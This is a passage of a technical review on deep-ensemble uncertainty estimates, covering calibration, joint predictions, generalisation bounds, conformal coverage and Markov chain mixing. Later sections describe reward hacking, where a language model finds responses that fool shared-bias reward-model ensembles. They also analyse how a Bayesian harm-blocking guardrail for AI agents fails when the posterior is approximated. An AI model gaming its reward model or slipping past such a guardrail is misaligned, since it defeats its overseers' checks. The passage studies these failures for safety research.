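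Ensembles clearly fail with graph neural networks. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* tested five-member ensembles on eight datasets. One task was to predict traffic speeds on a road network. The trivial baseline was a single normal distribution, fitted to the training speeds and used for every road. Its negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 1.37, compared with 2.51 for a single graph network and 2.39 for the ensemble. The ensemble estimated speeds more accurately than the baseline, but it was so overconfident that it gave the true speeds less than half as much probability density as the baseline did. A Bayesian graph network scored 1.32 and a Gaussian process designed for graphs scored 0.98, so better uncertainty estimates were possible.

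Ensembling had smaller effects on the other datasets. On the main classification tasks, it raised the probability of the correct labels by less than 1%, compared with about 20% on classic image benchmarks. For regression, the gain was typically about 5%. It reached 14% on the best dataset, but the calibration error there doubled. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results, so a single graph network is nearly as good as an ensemble for most of these tasks.

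### Ranking errors and recognising unfamiliar inputs

Calibration matters less than ranking when a system handles most cases itself and passes the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and hands over the 10% of cases it is least sure about. A perfect ranking would put all its errors in that 10% and leave none in the remaining cases, while a random ranking would leave it wrong on about 10% of them.

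In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) explains why calibration alone cannot fix a bad ranking of inputs by certainty. With two classes, temperature scaling changes the probabilities but not the order of the inputs from most to least certain. With more classes, it can reorder some of them. Rabanser's method saves copies of one network at intervals during training and measures how much their predictions differ. It ranked inputs by their likelihood of error as well as the best existing methods did, and it needs only one training run, whereas a deep ensemble needs several. Fort and colleagues had found that networks from late in one run give similar labels, but the remaining differences are evidently informative enough for this ranking.

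*Lost in the Folds* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble for outlining structures in medical images: deep ensembles, whose members train independently on the full dataset, and cross-validation ensembles, whose members each train on a different part of it. Both were equally accurate, but deep ensembles were better calibrated and better at identifying the images on which they failed. Cross-validation ensembles corresponded more closely to disagreements between human experts on two datasets. The differences were modest when the test data shifted.

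*A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared eight techniques, including deep ensembles, dropout, temperature scaling and conformal prediction. The data came from photoplethysmography, which measures the pulse by shining light into the skin, as many smartwatches do. The study tested the techniques on detecting an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation) and on two versions of a blood pressure task. The best technique depended on the task, how uncertainty was expressed, the metric, and whether reliability was measured over all the data or within smaller groups.

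Reliability within subgroups is particularly important in medicine. For example, 90% intervals for blood pressure could contain the true value for every patient with normal pressure but for only half of those with high pressure. If one patient in five had high pressure, overall coverage would be exactly 90%, even though the intervals would be least reliable for the patients who most need them. Bench and colleagues recommend checking reliability at this smaller scale because a doctor may have only a few measurements from each patient.

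*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on ordinary images, the most heavily corrupted images and photographs of house numbers. Deep ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration and were best at separating familiar from unfamiliar images. BatchEnsemble uses fewer computing resources, and its members share most of their weights. Its members barely disagreed, and it behaved much like one network. However, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble did better than a deep ensemble and dropout on Adult, a tabular dataset of personal incomes, giving the best uncertainty estimates when the test data differed from the training data.

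Some single networks recognise unfamiliar images better than an ensemble. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) compared an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with MoDEX, a single model that combines several internal "expert opinions" in one pass. The two were almost equally accurate, at 92.6% for the ensemble and 92.5% for MoDEX. At separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, the ensemble scored 84.8 and MoDEX 91.6. Their scores were nearly equal when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which looks much more like CIFAR-10. At detecting their own errors, the ensemble scored 99.3 and MoDEX 99.2, but Ashukha and colleagues warn that such scores are not comparable between models because each model makes different errors.

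### Predicting several labels together

A stricter test scores joint predictions, which give a probability for a whole combination of labels. It can expose errors that don't show up when each label is scored separately. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two coins. One is fair, and the other is a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. For both, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is 0.5, but the probability of ten heads in a row is about 0.001 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the trick coin.

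An ensemble makes a joint prediction by multiplying the probabilities within each member and then averaging over members:

p(y₁, …, y_τ | x₁, …, x_τ) = (1/M) Σₘ Πₜ p(yₜ | xₜ, θₘ)

Each ensemble member treats the labels as independent, so any dependence between labels in the ensemble's prediction has to come from disagreement among the members. Here is how four predictors would do on the trick coin.

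| Predictor | Heads on the next flip | Ten heads in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One network at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Two members, at 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Two members, at 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.174 |
| Correct answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four predictors are perfectly calibrated on single flips, and no test on single flips can distinguish them. An ensemble predicts ten flips well only if its members disagree by the right amount. The same applies to joint predictions on different inputs. If two photographs show the same unfamiliar species, a classifier's joint prediction should imply that it is either right about both or wrong about both.

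The Neural Testbed generates two-class problems from random networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, so the true label probabilities are known. Osband and colleagues scored predictions for one label and for ten by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones, where lower is better.

| Method | One label | Ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
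| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient Markov chain | 0.122 | 0.947 |

On ten labels, the plain ensemble was hardly better than a single network. A prior function is a fixed random function added to a member's output, similar to the one He and colleagues used to correct the variance of wide networks. Each member is trained to fit the data with this function included, so members agree near the data and differ elsewhere. Adding prior functions made little difference to predictions of single labels, but it made a large difference to joint predictions when data were scarce. The Markov chain did best but required orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

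In a task where a program chose between options and learned from the rewards, its success also correlated strongly with the score for joint predictions of ten labels, but not significantly with the one-label score. The test problems were artificial and had only two inputs, so they are useful for checking methods but not for predicting how well those methods will work on photographs.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), by the same team, trained 100 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and tested ensembles of up to 100 members. Larger ensembles made better joint predictions, but none matched an "epinet", a small network attached to one trained ResNet. The ResNet and epinet together had fewer weights than two ensemble members. The epinet, which includes a fixed prior function, takes image features and a random vector as input, and different random vectors act as different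 ensemble members. For ordinary predictions about one image, a larger ResNet did better than an ensemble with the same number of weights.

Joint predictions can help choose a batch of experiments. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) applies this approach to molecules, where synthesising ten candidates that are all likely to fail for the same reason would be wasteful.

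### Fine-tuned language models

Few people can afford to train several large language models from scratch, so most ensembles of them consist of LoRA adapters on one frozen model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that such adapters disagree with one another much less than full networks do. *Soft Specialists* (2026) proposes training the adapters together so that they influence one another.

Bayesian adapters can still be poorly calibrated on data unlike their training data. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compared several adapter methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One method, C-LoRA, had 86.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 6.5 percentage points on the science questions it was tuned for. On two similar question sets, its calibration error stayed between 5 and 8 points. On chemistry and physics questions, its accuracy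 fell to 45.6% and 40.4%, and its calibration error rose to 26.5 and 30.3 points. C-LoRA is not an ensemble, but an ensemble of adapters would also depend on what the shared model learned about chemistry and physics.

### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Reward models are a harder test for ensembles than a fixed test set. A reward model learns from human judgements to score a language model's responses, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. The language model may find responses that score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model must therefore be reliable on the kinds of responses that optimisation will produce, not only on those people have already labelled.

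Developers can combine the scores of several reward models by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The table shows five reward models' scores for three responses. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the scores, the measure used in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026).

| Response | True reward | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
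| Good answer | 1 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Fools one model | 0 | −0.1, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 6.0 | 1.2 | −0.1 | 2.68 |
| Fools all models | 0 | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.16 |

Ranking responses by their mean score across the ensemble puts the response that fools one model above the good answer. Ranking by the lowest score corrects this, as does subtracting even a small penalty for disagreement from the mean. But all three rules prefer the response that fools every model, and disagreement can't be used to detect this error because the models disagree as little about that response as about the good answer.

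*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this for the mean of an ensemble of reward models. If the reward models' errors are independent and average out to zero, the gap between the resulting language model's true reward and the best achievable value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n reward models. If the reward models share a bias, adding more of them removes only the independent part of the error, and training converges to the language model that is best according to the biased average.

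*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which conservative rules, such as taking the ensemble's lowest score, substantially reduced reward hacking, particularly when the human labels were noisy. Work from 2023 found that ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs were more robust than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more robust ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members shared some of the same failures.

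The review also describes a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who trained bootstrap ensembles of reward models, all starting from the same language model. They used the models' disagreement to choose which examples people should label next, but this worked no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and they attributed this partly to the models' shared starting point.

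More recent designs are meant to produce useful variety with less compute. According to the overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), some ensembles share one network and give each member only its own final layer, while others give each member its own LoRA adapter. The adapters were more effective against reward hacking. Pretraining each member separately would give more variety than either design, but it would take far more compute.

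## What can be proved about an ensemble

A proof about ensembles can cover cases that nobody has tested, but only where its assumptions hold. Ensembles have solid guarantees about loss and coverage, neither of which depends on the posterior. Markov chains are guaranteed to converge to the posterior only if they run far longer than is feasible for a large network whose posterior has separate modes.

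### The ensemble and its average member

An ensemble's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members, provided that the loss is convex. This means that its graph never falls below any of its tangent lines. The log loss, the squared error and the Brier score are all convex. Write φ(p) for the loss of prediction p when the true answer is fixed, and p̄ for the average of the members' predictions p₁, …, p_M. The tangent at p̄ gives

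φ(pₘ) ≥ φ(p̄) + φ′(p̄)(pₘ − p̄)

Now average both sides over the members. The differences pₘ − p̄ average to zero, which leaves Jensen's inequality:

(1/M) Σₘ φ(pₘ) ≥ φ(p̄)

This holds for every input and label separately, so it remains true when the data shift.

This result compares the ensemble's loss with the average loss of its members, so the best member may still do better than the ensemble. Suppose one network always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another always gives it 0.5. Their log losses are 0.11 and 0.69, with a mean of 0.40. The averaged prediction of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36, which is below the mean but more than three times the better network's loss.

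McAfee and Barnes found that their El Niño ensembles beat every member over the full forecast range, but no theorem guarantees this. *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* (Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa, 2021) gives the exact condition for squared error. The ensemble beats a particular network exactly when the variance among members' predictions exceeds the gap between the members' average loss and that network's loss. If the members' average loss is 1.0 and the best member's loss is 0.8, the variance must exceed 0.2 for the ensemble to beat the best member.

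Jensen's inequality also shows that adding members helps on average. An ensemble of K + 1 networks is the average of the K + 1 smaller ensembles that each leave out one network, so its loss is at most their average loss. The expected loss therefore never rises as the ensemble gains independently trained members. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) proves this result and shows that it holds only for convex losses.

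The error rate is not convex. If each member is independently right about an image with probability 0.6, a majority vote of 11 is right 75% of the time, but only 25% of the time if that probability is 0.4. Mattei and Garreau saw this pattern when they used dropout to distinguish melanomas from benign skin lesions. As the ensemble grew, accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble classified correctly and fell on the others, with no clear trend overall. Log loss improved on both groups.

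### PAC-Bayes bounds

Jensen's inequality does not limit how large the loss on new data can be. PAC-Bayes bounds do ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Beck, Ochs and Fadili (2026), in *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds*, state a classic version by David McAllester. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, and one must choose a distribution P over networks before seeing the n examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples, every distribution Q satisfies

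R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( [KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(n/δ)] / (2(n − 1)) )

R(Q) is the expected loss on new data for a network drawn from Q, and R̂(Q) is the average loss of such networks on the n examples. Researchers call P the prior and Q the posterior, but Q can be any distribution, not just the one given by Bayes' rule. If the loss is convex, the bound also holds for the averaged prediction, by Jensen's inequality.

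A deep ensemble corresponds to Q = π_ens, the equal mixture of point masses on its members. If P is continuous, such as a normal distribution, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P is infinite. If we replace each point mass with a narrow Gaussian, dividing the Gaussian's width by ten adds about 2.3 to the divergence for every weight, or about 23,000 for a network with 10,000 weights. The divergence therefore grows without limit as the width goes to zero.

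Choosing a better P doesn't solve this. Any distribution can give positive probability to at most countably many points. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) points out that if the output of a deterministic training method has a continuous distribution over random datasets, it has zero probability of being one of those points.

Computers, however, store each weight with a finite number of bits. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019) uses priors over these finite-precision settings, which makes the divergence finite, though it can still be large. With 10,000 weights of 32 bits each and a uniform prior, the divergence is about 222,000. For 50,000 examples, the square root is then about 1.5, so the bound is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1.

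Beck and colleagues replace the divergence with an optimal transport distance, which measures the cost of moving probability from where P has it to where Q has it. This distance can be finite for point masses. But their bound requires that networks close under the chosen cost have similar gaps between their loss on the examples and their expected loss. They stress that one must verify this for each problem, and they do so for linear regression with bounded data and weights. Another of their bounds uses total variation, which compares the probabilities that P and Q give to the same sets. The total variation between point masses and a continuous prior is always 1, its maximum, so this bound does not get tighter when an ensemble stays closer to the prior.

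### Bounds for a vote of trained networks

Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, avoid the infinite divergence by training the networks first and then treating them as the only possible predictors. If the prior gives each of M networks a probability of 1/M, the divergence is at most ln M, which is about 3.2 for 24 networks. The bound then requires examples that were not used in training. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) also works with a finite set of predictors.

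Their bound comes from *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020). Let W be the total weight of the members that are wrong about an input. The vote can be wrong only if W is at least ½, so Markov's inequality gives

P(vote is wrong) ≤ P(W² ≥ ¼) ≤ 4 E[W²]

E[W²] is the tandem loss, the probability that two members, drawn independently according to their weights, are both wrong about the same random input. The full bound allows for the error in estimating this from n held-out examples:

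error rate ≤ 4 [ T̂ / (1 − λ/2) + (2 KL(ρ ‖ π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (λ(1 − λ/2)n) ]

Here T̂ is the tandem loss on the held-out examples, ρ is the set of voting weights, π is the prior over members, and λ is any number between 0 and 2. Suppose the members have equal weights and a tandem loss of 4% on 5,000 examples. With δ = 0.05 and the best λ, the bound is 21%. Unlimited data would lower it only to 16%, because the bound multiplies the tandem loss by four.

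The bound holds for all voting weights at once, so one can choose the weights that minimise it on the same held-out data. Hauptvogel and Igel did this for ensembles that included copies of each network saved partway through training. The table shows the accuracy the bound guarantees with 95% confidence and the accuracy they measured.

| Network and dataset | Guaranteed, equal weights | Guaranteed, chosen weights | Measured, chosen weights |
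|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 42.5% | 74.3% | 93.8% |
| WideResNet28-10, CIFAR-10 | 79.4% | 83.3% | 96.6% |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 12.7% | 79.1% |
| ResNet50, EyePACS (retina images) | 68.6% | 69.5% | 91.2% |

The guarantees are valid but far below the measured accuracy. For an ensemble whose weights are fixed, a much simpler method gives a tighter guarantee. The held-out error rate is an average of independent outcomes, so by Hoeffding's inequality the true rate exceeds it by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ, where n is the number of held-out examples. For 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this margin is 1.7 percentage points, so a fixed vote that is right on 93.8% of them has an accuracy of at least 92.1%, with 95% confidence.

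The tandem bound is more useful for choosing weights than a bound that scores members individually. Hauptvogel and Igel found that minimising the individual bound put all the weight on one network, while minimising the tandem bound spread the weight. When they used only the final networks, the ensemble with the chosen weights was about as accurate as one with equal weights. The guarantee no longer holds if one also trains the networks on the held-out data.

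These bounds also need independent examples. *Margin Certificates for Voting Classifiers under Mixing Dependence* (2026) computed a bound for a vote of nine ResNets on a sequence of 128,000 examples, each dependent on those before it. At one level of dependence, the bound was based on only 256 nearly independent blocks. It limited the error rate to 1.63, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. Another certificate that used more detail about the dependence remained narrow.

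### Coverage from a calibration set

Split conformal prediction turns any classifier's output into sets of labels with a stated coverage. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) traces the method to work by Papadopoulos and co-authors in 2002. For an ensemble and a target of 90%, the method works as follows.

1. Train the ensemble on one part of the data and keep 999 other labelled examples for calibration.
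2. Give each calibration example a score of 1 minus the ensemble's probability for its true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.93, for example, the set contains every label to which the ensemble gives a probability of at least 7%.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the short proof. It assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set contains the true label if that rank is 900 or lower, which happens 90% of the time. Ties can only raise the coverage.

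The proof doesn't depend on how the ensemble works. An untrained network would also reach 90% coverage, though its sets would contain many more labels than those of a better ensemble. So reaching 90% coverage is no evidence that the posterior is correct.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over inputs. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) applies the method and gives the distribution of coverage for one fixed calibration set. With 999 examples, this distribution is Beta(900, 100), so the coverage is usually between 88% and 92%. The standard deviation of the coverage is about 1 percentage point with 999 examples and about 3 with 99.

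Averaging over inputs is a more serious limitation, because overall coverage of 90% can hide much lower coverage in a subgroup, as in the blood pressure example. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns that people often misread the guarantee as applying to the particular prediction set in front of them. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that coverage for each individual input is impossible to guarantee, although users can guarantee overall coverage, with high probability, for the calibration set they have. Variants of the method can provide coverage within groups of inputs, but the user has to define the groups.

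Exchangeability fails when the data shift. A cutoff computed from simulations of the years before 1950 would carry no guarantee for El Niño forecasts of the 2040s, where McAfee and Barnes found larger errors.

### Why chains take so long to cross

The convergence theorem for Markov chains applies in the limit of an infinitely long run. The length a real run needs depends on how often the chain moves between modes, and a short argument shows why these moves can be extremely rare.

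If a chain's steps are too short to jump over the barrier between modes A and B, it must enter the barrier region, which has posterior probability b, to get from A to B. A chain that starts with a draw from the posterior has probability b of being in that region at any given step, so its chance of entering within N steps is at most Nb. If the chain starts from a typical point in a mode with half of the posterior probability, the chance is at most 2Nb.

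If the barrier region has about the same volume as the mode but a log density lower by h, then b is roughly e^(−h), and the chain needs on the order of e^h steps to cross. That is about 22,000 steps for h = 10 and 490 million for h = 20. In the earlier example of a network trained on 50,000 images, where the barrier is 500, it is about 10^217. Doubling the data in the same proportions doubles h, which squares the number of steps.

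The volume of the barrier region matters as well as its height. If a wide region of fairly good networks connects two modes, b can be much larger than the density alone suggests. The loss along a straight line between two solutions is therefore not enough to calculate the crossing time for a large network.

Theorems that give a rate of convergence usually rely on assumptions that exclude the difficult cases. Wild and colleagues note that the known rates they could adapt to their noisy, repulsive ensemble require strong convexity, which rules out separate modes. They add that even plain Langevin sampling has no rates that apply to posteriors with separate modes.

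### What restarts can certify

Training from new starting points avoids the wait but gives a different kind of guarantee. If a random starting point falls in a basin of attraction with probability q, then M independent runs all miss that basin with probability (1 − q)^M. For ten runs to have at least a 95% chance of finding it, q must be at least 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

| Runs | Smallest share of starts found with 95% probability |
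|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If all ten runs end in the same basin, we can say with 95% confidence that the other basins together hold less than 26% of the starts. This doesn't limit their share of the posterior. A basin with 1% of the starts could hold 90% of the posterior probability, and ten runs would miss it 90% of the time.

Drawing the starting weights from the prior doesn't close this gap. A basin with 1% of the prior probability holds 90% of the posterior if its average likelihood is 891 times that of the rest of the weight space. With 50,000 training examples, that ratio requires a difference of only 0.00014 in log-likelihood per example.

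The certificate is weaker still when every run ends in a different basin. A standard estimate of the share of starting points that lie in undiscovered basins is the fraction of runs that ended in a basin no other run reached. For the 1,000 ResNet-18 networks of Laurent and colleagues, no two of which appeared to compute the same function, that estimate is 100%.

### Safety bounds that start from a posterior

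Some proposed safety guarantees rely on posterior probabilities, so a missing mode could make them fail. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if the probability that it causes harm may be too high. Different theories of the world can fit the same data and disagree about the harm, so the guardrail needs a bound on this probability that holds under the true theory, even though it is unknown which theory is true.

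The main argument applies when the list of theories is countable and includes the true one, whose prior probability p* is above zero. The argument has four steps.

1. Let w be the posterior probability of the true theory. The expected value of 1/w never rises as data arrive. It starts at 1/p*, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/(δp*) is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, w therefore never falls below δp*.
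2. Sort the theories from most to least probable. Keep each theory whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it.
3. Choose α below δp*. Since the combined probability is at most 1, the theories kept then include the true one whenever step 1 holds.
4. The highest probability of harm among the theories kept is therefore at least the true probability of harm.

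The argument holds even if the data are not independent. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound, calculated from the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability. This bound holds only after some unknown number of observations.

For example, suppose p* = δ = 0.05 and α = 0.002, and the true theory is C.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
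|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The average probability of harm is just under 1%, so a guardrail that applies a 5% limit to the posterior predictive would allow the action. The cautious rule keeps all three theories and blocks the action, because the probability of harm under theory C is 80%.

Suppose we use an ensemble in place of the posterior. If no training run ends in C, the list no longer contains the true theory, so step 3 fails. The highest remaining estimate is 1%, so the guardrail allows the action, and no choice of α can correct this.

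If the ensemble includes C but estimates its probability as 0.001 instead of 0.01, step 1 still holds for the exact posterior but not for the estimate, so step 2 discards C. If we knew that the estimates were never too low by more than a factor of c, we could restore the guarantee by dividing α by c. No known result provides such a factor for large networks, and neither does the restart calculation.

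One could also ignore the weights and use the highest estimate of harm from any member. Underweighting a member then no longer matters, and the method needs only one member that predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does. It still fails if every member underestimates the harm, much as all the reward models in an ensemble can overrate the same bad response.

Treating each setting of a network's weights as a theory raises another problem, similar to the one with PAC-Bayes bounds. Under a continuous prior, each setting has probability zero, so p* = 0 and no positive α is small enough. Rounding 10,000 weights to 32 bits each and using a uniform prior gives p* = 2^(−320,000), but α would then have to be so small that the rule could hardly exclude anything. Bengio and colleagues suggest that bounds based on partial explanations might avoid the need for a single theory that is correct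 in every respect.

Even an exact posterior does not make the guardrail practical. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simulated task in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options and an episode ended in an "explosion" if the reward was too high. There were 1,024 equally likely reward vectors, so δ = 0.05 would require α below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, it usually underestimated the harm of dangerous actions. Bengio and colleagues list estimating the posterior efficiently and correcting safely for a learned estimator's errors as open problems.
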